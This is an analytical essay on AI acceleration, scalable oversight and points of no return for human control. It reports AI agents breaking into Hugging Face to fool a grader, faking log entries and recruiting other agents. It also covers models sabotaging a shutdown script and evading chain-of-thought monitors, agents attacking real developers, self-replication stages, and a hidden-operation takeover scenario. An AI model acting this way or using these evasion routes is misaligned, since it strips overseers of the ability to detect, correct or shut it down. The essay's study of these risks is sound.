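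Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical and guesses that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. Anthropic's fourfold gain could therefore be almost enough to double the pace or far from it, depending on how much of the research is held up waiting for people.

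Cunningham and colleagues tried to locate the threshold itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year
- the rise in research effort from one extra point on the index, which nobody has measured well
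- the response of capability to better algorithms, about 6.5 on their scale

Progress feeds itself if the product exceeds 1. The unmeasured quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is an overestimate and conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

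Their average could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain came over the last eight points, it was 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain over those eight points was only twofold, it was again 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect has been growing, so a calculation based on the past two years can't establish the next model's effect.

AI progress has sped up, but this is poor evidence for a feedback loop. The best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at that time, and AI systems were still doing very little research.

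Mythos Preview looked like a better candidate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures, reports that the company's trend line became either 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep, depending on which earlier model marks the bend. The commentary also gives reasons for doubt, since Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than its predecessors, and Anthropic's internal tests may make its models look better than they are. Epoch AI's data to the start of September 2026 show the frontier gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes a lasting acceleration unlikely.

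Chan and colleagues also think the gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They note that some extrapolations have AI systems completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also list many weaknesses in today's systems, which cheat on tasks, misreport their own work, and fail some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

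### Thorstad's objections

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, a prospect that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil made famous as the singularity. Thorstad argues that defenders of this claim assume sustained, rapid growth in intelligence without giving enough evidence for it.

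One of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. They do. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But this growing difficulty prevents an explosion only if it outpaces the growth of the workforce. Over the same period, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. If chips had designed chips with no other inputs, progress would have exploded even though ideas were getting harder to find.

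Chips can help design new chips, but making them requires factories, which take years to build. This supports another of Thorstad's objections, that progress will run into bottlenecks. That objection has held up well. The disputes about experiments and training time are all about bottlenecks, and nobody has shown that AI systems can get round them.

Thorstad also points to physical limits, which mean that any explosion must eventually end, though not necessarily early. Software would be about a thousand times as efficient after only ten doublings, and neither side knows how many doublings are possible.

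Thorstad's objection that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it is harder to assess, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling the index changes two factors in the calculation in opposite directions, so the product stays the same. By that calculation Thorstad is right so far, but one or two good models could erase the margin.

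Finally, he argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The present evidence for a singularity, a few uncertain estimates of *r* and some surveys of company staff, falls well short of that. But a tenfold speed-up lasting a few years is a much weaker claim, and most of his objections don't rule it out.

### What speed does to control

Passing *r* = 1 would leave people less time to stop the process, but it would not remove their power to do so. The research would still run on chips in data centres, and people could still cut off the electricity unless the AI systems had acquired some means of preventing it.

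Suppose a company needs three months to test a new system for dangerous behaviour. If progress is ten times as fast as today, the technology will advance during the test by as much as it now does in two and a half years. The company can keep control by waiting for the results, but it would fall much further behind a rival that does not wait than it would today.

In Russell's inequality, acceleration shortens the time until AI reaches the loss-of-control level. The time needed to solve the control problem shrinks equally only if AI systems speed up safety research just as much. Chan and colleagues think AI systems could help with that research, but Ord expects the time until loss of control to shrink more, partly because companies and governments would still have to deliberate at human speed.

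Handing AI research over to AI could also make mistakes harder to correct. People who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice a fault and may lose the expertise to recognise one. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. A fault that engineers could have fixed in one model would then be present in its successors too.

AI progress could speed up sharply even without an explosion. If *r* were only 0.8, but AI systems made research ten times as fast when they took over, a doubling of efficiency that takes six months today would at first take about 18 days. Each later doubling would take longer than the last, and after roughly two years and four months the pace would be back to where it started. By then software would be about 10,000 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken more than six and a half years at the old pace.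 A company that needed three months for each safety test would have time for nine tests during that gain, instead of the twenty-six it could have run at the old pace.

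## When can people no longer check what AI does?

Even a company with time for every safety test needs somebody who can judge the results. This gets harder as the capability gap widens, meaning that AI systems become more capable relative to the people or programs that oversee them. Overseers might eventually miss most serious mistakes and deceptions while still approving everything. Researchers have begun to measure how often overseers succeed, so they can study whether oversight fails suddenly or gradually.

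### Weaker judges and stronger systems

AI companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards the convincing one. Scalable oversight is the attempt to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with help from AI.

The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The judge might never find the flaw in a long argument unaided, but may recognise it once the other debater points it out. This works only if it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct.

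### Putting a number on the gap

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of either AI capability or the capacity to control it, so the gap between them can't serve as a universal safety threshold. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by turning oversight into games with a clear winner and giving the players Elo ratings, as chess organisations do.

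If the system trying to evade oversight has a rating *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

For a gap of 200 points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the overseer's chance is 1 ÷ 4.16, or 24%.

| Gap (*d*) | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The curve is smooth, and even at its steepest point, a gap of zero, giving the system a 100-point lead only lowers the overseer's chance of success from 50% to 36%. No particular gap marks the end of oversight, so any cut-off depends on how much failure people will tolerate. Limiting failures to one in ten requires an overseer rated about 380 points above the system. One in a hundred requires a lead of about 800 points, and one in 10,000 requires about 1,600.

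A less intelligent overseer can have the higher rating if the game favours overseers, just as a mediocre chess player with an extra queen can beat a strong one.

An overseer needs a larger lead when it must catch many attempts. Suppose an AI system gets 1,000 chances to slip something past its overseer, and a single success would be a disaster. An overseer 800 points ahead catches 99% of attempts, but has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of catching all 1,000. An overseer 1,600 points ahead has a 90% chance. As the lead shrinks, the chance of catching all 1,000 falls from 90% to 10% over about 540 points, which is somewhat steeper than the 760 or so points for a single attempt. But the main effect of repetition is that oversight fails earlier, while the overseer still looks far superior.

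### What happened in the games

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other. They measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and estimated how much each extra point changed a model's rating in each game. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of winning against a system 400 points higher in general ability.

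| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer | Both, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems argue | The judge only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Both, attackers more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

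In debate, a judge who tossed a coin would win 50% of the time, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games. The much higher result for debate therefore cannot be compared directly with the others. The 400 in the Elo formula refers to ratings in the game itself, so it is not the same as the 400 points here.

The details of Backdoor Code are more reassuring than the percentage. The more capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. But these backdoors were simpler than real ones, and all the attackers were instructed to misbehave. A model with such aims of its own might act differently. The 400-point figures are extrapolated from fitted lines, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

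### Chains of overseers

People might be able to oversee a much more capable AI model in stages. They would use a trusted model to check one that is slightly more capable and, if it passes, use that one to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Whether this helps depends on who has the advantage when overseer and opponent are equally able. The table applies the Elo formula to a system 800 points above the first overseer. It assumes that every point of general ability adds one point to both sides' ratings in the game.

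| Overseer's advantage against an equal | One check | Two checks | Four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

A chain of checks can oversee much stronger systems than a single check could if the overseer has a large advantage, because each small step is then nearly safe. Without any advantage, the overseer loses at least half the time even against an equal, so extra checks add more ways to fail. The success rates in the four games already assume the best number of checks for each game, so chaining did not make oversight reliable there. Engels and colleagues found that the rates fell further against stronger systems.

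A chain also relies on AI judges, which may not benefit from debate as people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading debates raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues also ran experiments with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

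Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who had a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

This is good evidence that debate helps people who start out wrong. But even with the best method, about a third of the judgements were wrong, compared with the half expected from guessing. People who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

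In an earlier study, *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a version of GPT-4 was correct most of the time, but not always. Reading the model's arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

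Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either the model alone or people alone. This seems to be partly because people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test whether an oversight method works better than simply accepting the AI's answers. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, without catching a single error. If the system's accuracy rises to 99%, so does the person's. A team's accuracy can therefore keep rising while its oversight disappears, and people can detect this only by counting how many of the system's errors the team catches.

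### When checking is easier than producing

A common reply is that an overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the AI, because checking work is often much easier than producing it. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two.

For some tasks the capability gap doesn't matter. Engels and colleagues first tried their method on a game in which two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who opens with 1 can always bring the count to 6, then 11, 16 and 21, so a child who knows this trick and goes first will beat a superintelligence.

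People can check formal proofs in mathematics and software without following the argument. The author writes the proof in a precise computer language, and a small program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Unless the checker has a bug, a cleverer author has no better chance of getting a false proof through.

However, the checker shows only that the stated claim is true, and people still have to decide whether it is the claim they needed. For example, a proof that a banking program never lets a balance fall below zero does not show that the program pays the right person. For many important tasks, such as giving honest advice or choosing a sensible research plan, nobody knows how to write the requirement in a form a machine could check.

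Most everyday checks are weaker than a proof, and people trust them too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed 28 of these 71 errors. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

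Participants readily noticed errors that made the tests fail. These failures also seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people overseeing a system that is usually right get little practice at doubting it.

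People are better at checking when they know exactly what to look for. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 204 people checked court filings against a list of requirements, such as the debtor's address. AI assistance made them more accurate. They sometimes relied on it too much but still caught most of its mistakes. Someone looking for deliberate deception has no such list and has to rule out every place it could be hidden, since a deceiver needs only one.

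### Too much to check, too little time

An overseer who could find a mistake may not have time to look for it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, one person can review about 44 tasks in an eight-hour day. If AI agents produce 50 a day, the backlog grows by about six tasks every day.

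So capacity, unlike skill, has a sharp threshold. A team that crosses it can easily recover by hiring another reviewer or slowing the agents down. But reviewers under pressure can also avoid a backlog by spending less time on each task. At 80 tasks a day, they have six minutes for each, about as long as people spent when they missed the error. The quality of review then falls gradually, with no sharp threshold, which is harder to notice because all the work still gets approved.

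*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. Scientific publishing already has this problem. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented by AI. The reviewers had not checked whether these references existed, although doing so takes no special ability.

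The best-known military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify people in Gaza as targets. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites investigative reports that analysts, who had performance standards to meet, spent only twenty seconds verifying a target. In an account that Common Dreams quotes from the magazine +972, one intelligence source described checking only that the target was a man, doing dozens of these checks a day, and feeling of no use "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to The Conversation, the Israeli military responded that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

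*From Democracies to Autocracies* puts Lavender's error rate in identifying people at 10%. If the source's account is accurate, the analysts checked only that a target was male, so spending longer on that check would not have shown them that he was the wrong man. They could still refuse to approve a strike, but they had not gathered the information that would have given them a reason to refuse.

Approval can become automatic in calmer settings too. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that as AI agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness. The software blog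 Hyrax describes a test that gives better evidence. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, about 14%, and their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%.

Anthropic has made the automatic check the default for most of its plans. It has a commercial interest in this, since it also reports that customers get more work done in automatic mode. On these figures, the change probably makes the product safer. But people who rely on the classifier are no longer judging the agent's actions themselves, so they need some way to judge the classifier. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with military AI agents, which people could oversee only through another AI tool that interprets events for them. The paper leaves open whether that would be enough.

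Even a correct judgement can come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines losing control inside an AI company as no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI systems in time to prevent serious harm. If monitors take 30 minutes to raise an alarm and an agent can do irreversible damage in ten, being able to switch the agent off won't prevent the damage.

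### Reasoning that stops being informative

Overseers can partly make up for being less capable than an AI system if they can see how it reached its answer. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. AI companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. How much the text reveals is called its monitorability. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that, according to Gizmodo, described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

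OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra generally respected security restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved less, but to the extent that the monitors relied on the chain of thought, they may also have caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Only checks on what Astra did can distinguish these explanations, and OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing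 methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Monitorability can change much more abruptly than the Elo curve suggests. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of a model's control over its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra in a single step. An AI company can change how its models reason from one release to the next, so overseers could lose the chain of thought as a source of information without gradual warning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, predicts that monitoring the chain of thought will very probably no longer work within a year. That is one commentator's forecast, and it depends on what companies decide to build.

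Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. A company could return to a more readable design, but it would lose efficiency that its rivals kept. Kokotajlo therefore urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

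## What would make AI impossible to switch off?

Even if nobody can follow a model's reasoning, people can still cut the power to the computers that run it. The hard point of no return is the moment when AI systems can prevent that. To get there, a system would need several things at once:

- a reason to resist a shutdown
- enough time to act before anyone notices and responds
- computers that its developer does not control
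- a supply of money and computing power
- a way to keep power stations, chip factories and repairs going without human labour

The first item concerns the system's goal, and the rest concern its abilities. The abilities could come first. Stix and colleagues call it a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could get, enough access and skill to cause loss of control, but nothing has yet triggered it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or a malfunction. Evidence for one item is not evidence for the others, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about all such chains of events.

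### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible.

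In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts for METR. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered each other through a shared software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the attacking agents did not need the answers to their tasks, because the group had already worked out how to generate them. But they expected an automated grader to check how they had got their answers, and they were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. (OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions in its report.) The grader made no such check, so the agents could apparently have cheated without attacking anybody.

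OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the server programs that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible.

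### A reason to resist

An AI system pursuing almost any goal could have a reason to resist being shut down, even without a fear of death, because a shutdown would usually stop it from reaching that goal. Russell's usual example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. How strongly this applies depends on the system and its constraints, and not every capable AI will necessarily resist. In 2025, however, Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models working through a set of maths problems sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished.

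The Hugging Face agents were often careless of their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and pressured them. A group whose members make sacrifices for a shared project might also defend the project, so this isn't very reassuring. But in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents tampered with records to trick the grader and never wrote about deceiving people. The incident is therefore little evidence that they would have resisted a shutdown.

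This condition is a matter of degree, because a model can behave this way rarely or often. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of the computer environment became more common during one of the research model's training runs, which had sometimes rewarded it. Developers can also train a model to behave this way less often, but with thousands of agents running, even rare behaviour will show up somewhere.

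### Time before anyone responds

At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first commands on one server program to high-level access across several groups of computers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off about two days after those first commands. OpenAI was much slower. Its agents reached the internet on 8 July, a monitoring tool raised the alert that led to their discovery on 19 July, and OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack a day later.

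OpenAI had already missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the software store, OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it. The company took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

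So the agents met this condition for a while, mostly because people responded too weakly to what they had noticed. A single attempt meets the condition, and succeeds, if the system needs less time than people take to stop it. Both times can change gradually, but the attempt either succeeds or fails.

AI systems could gain time by falsifying the records that people check. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out having missed larger fakes. Their findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

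### Computers, money and copies

In July, the agents' commands ran on other companies' computers, but the models kept running on OpenAI's, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down its own workloads. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

To escape this kind of shutdown, a model would have to copy its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, onto computers elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills this would take, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 evaluations that cover four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks include passing the identity checks for a financial service and buying computing power from a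 cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The test tasks are simplified, and some use simulated services. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. In reality they would have to complete every stage in sequence without being detected. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI also treats failure as more informative than success, because a model that can't complete the separate tasks probably can't replicate, while one that can complete them all might still fail to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*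 reported that there was no evidence at that time that models had tried to replicate without being instructed to.

These results are now a year old, and models have improved since. In a test described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models copied themselves onto another machine when instructed to. But they already had access to the weights, which an AI company would try to guard. The July incident also suggests progress at the last stage. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

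An escaped copy would also have to pay for computing power or steal it, and replace copies that people found. Whether the copies multiplied would depend on how many new copies each one started, on average, before somebody removed it. This number is like the multiplication factor in Fermi's uranium pile. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each copy can gather enough resources to start a new one every 20 days.

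| Average time until people remove a copy | New copies per copy | What 100 copies become after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.5 | fewer than 1 |
| 15 days | 0.75 | 6 |
| 20 days | 1 | 100 |
| 25 days | 1.25 | 931 |

There is a real tipping point here, at 20 days, even though the skills behind it improve gradually. People could reverse it by finding copies faster, but removing the last few copies could be much harder than stopping their growth. The computer worm Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still infecting machines more than a decade later. In practice nobody could switch it off everywhere, yet it never came close to running anything important. An AI system could similarly become impossible to eradicate long before it could force people to do anything.

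### Power, chips and repair

Escaped software would still need electricity, working chips and somebody to repair the machines. In 2026 people do nearly all of this work, and no AI system is close to being able to keep its machines running without them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026), but even that swarm would run on power that people supply. This gives people leverage that could last long after software escapes.

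Humans have more leverage over an AI system through some supplies than through others. Suppose a tenth of its chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. Half would still work after six and a half years, which is long enough for the system to do damage or build factories. Electricity is a much tighter constraint, because many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel and every grid needs people to balance and repair it.

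To use this leverage, people would have to know which machines to disconnect. A copy of the AI on a rented server might look like any other customer's software, and disconnecting a whole region would also disconnect its hospitals. A system might also keep its human workers by paying or deceiving them, and then it would not need robots.

The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* quotes Yoshua Bengio's warning that, in the longer term, AI might be able to act in the physical world without needing people. AI could also gain this independence gradually, as machines take over mining, manufacturing and repair one task at a time. But as with AI research, the last few tasks matter most. If robots run a chip factory except for one essential repair, the factory still depends on the people who make that repair.

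An AI system could also avoid most of these problems by staying where it is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, describes this route in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In her scenario, a group of agents sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disables the systems meant to find it. The company keeps paying for the agents' electricity and chips. As the company trains more capable models and delegates more work to them, the group recruits them. By the time the group controls AI development there, governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems.

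Cotra considers the July incident more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover, and thinks agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months. It is unclear what scale the first estimate uses. A commenter on her essay listed ways AI might take over, including a robot coup and an independent industrial base, and thought most of them would not be possible within six months. Another commenter replied that Cotra's six months refers only to the first step. On this route, people keep all their physical leverage until late in the process but don't know they need it.

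### When is the outcome settled?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Either a group of people or an AI system could have one. Bostrom argued that the leading AI project is more likely to gain one if progress is fast compared with its lead over its rivals.

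Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's. If it doubles every 18 days, six months is about ten doublings, so the leader's software is roughly a thousand times as efficient. But more efficient software doesn't necessarily bring more power. A system that could outthink every government but still needed people to run its power stations would have a decisive advantage only if it could make those people cooperate.

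Bostrom added that a misaligned system would have reason to behave well while it was weak and turn against people only once they could no longer stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, the outcome could be settled before any conflict was visible, and an off switch that had worked in every test might fail when people first needed it.

In the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on what the committee overseeing a leading AI company decides in October 2027, when it has evidence, but no proof, that the company's AI system Agent-4 is misaligned. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. Governments let the AI systems build a robot economy, and the systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, investigators confirm that it has been deceiving them, and the company shuts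 it down and builds safer systems.

When the committee meets, Agent-4 has no decisive strategic advantage, since people can still shut it down. In the first ending, they could also keep the robot factories from opening for some time afterward, but they don't, because the systems seem loyal and useful. So an AI's dependence on human industry can give people years of leverage without saving them. The committee could reconsider its decision a month later, but its mistake becomes harder to correct as the company hands more work to Agent-4 and its successor. In Bostrom's account, the advantage also builds gradually, so neither account requires a single decisive moment.

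### A preview or a faulty test?

The summary of *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026) calls the recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". By then there had been at least one other incident besides Hugging Face. AISI ran agents on a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to an account quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

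One Mythos 5 agent wrote that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting there were part of the test. Another left its login details and written instructions for other agents doing the same challenge, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at Secure, told SecurityBrief UK that this was not loss of control in the popular sense. The testers had deliberately turned off safety filters, and the agent was trying to solve the problem they had set. He pointed out that it never escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Its actions reached people outside the sandbox, but it was not running on computers of its own, so AISI could still switch it off.

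On the scale Stix and colleagues use, both incidents were deviations. The damage OpenAI describes is far below their boundary of about $1.4 billion, and neither incident involved a system that could survive without its developer or tester. The Hugging Face attack was harder to contain than the word "deviation" suggests, since OpenAI's clean-up in early July kept its agents off the internet for only a few days. AISI's self-replication tests don't belong on the scale, because they measured skills in a controlled setting and harmed nobody.

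There is good evidence that faulty tests contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. An automatic reviewer it offers customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

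Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* argues that disaster is more likely to come from people using AI to cause harm than from AI acting by itself. That may well be true, but both could happen, and the skills that let agents break into Hugging Face would also help human attackers.

The agents' reasoning is harder to attribute to the test. In July, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the magazine suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents they counted as already active on the message board took part.

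A hundredfold improvement does not eliminate the problem either. If one agent in 50 misbehaves during tests and one in 5,000 does so in ordinary use, a company running a million agents would still have 200 misbehaving, although its monitors might catch most of them.

People stopped the Hugging Face attack, but by then many of the agents were no longer running. Early on 12 July, less than a day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, a large share of their runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, so it faced the whole group for less than a day.

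## When would people be unwilling to switch AI off?

OpenAI lost some research time when it shut down the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, but hardly anybody outside the company depended on them. Alfour's soft point of no return concerns systems that people could still switch off but wouldn't, because they depend on them too heavily.

### Kaczynski's argument

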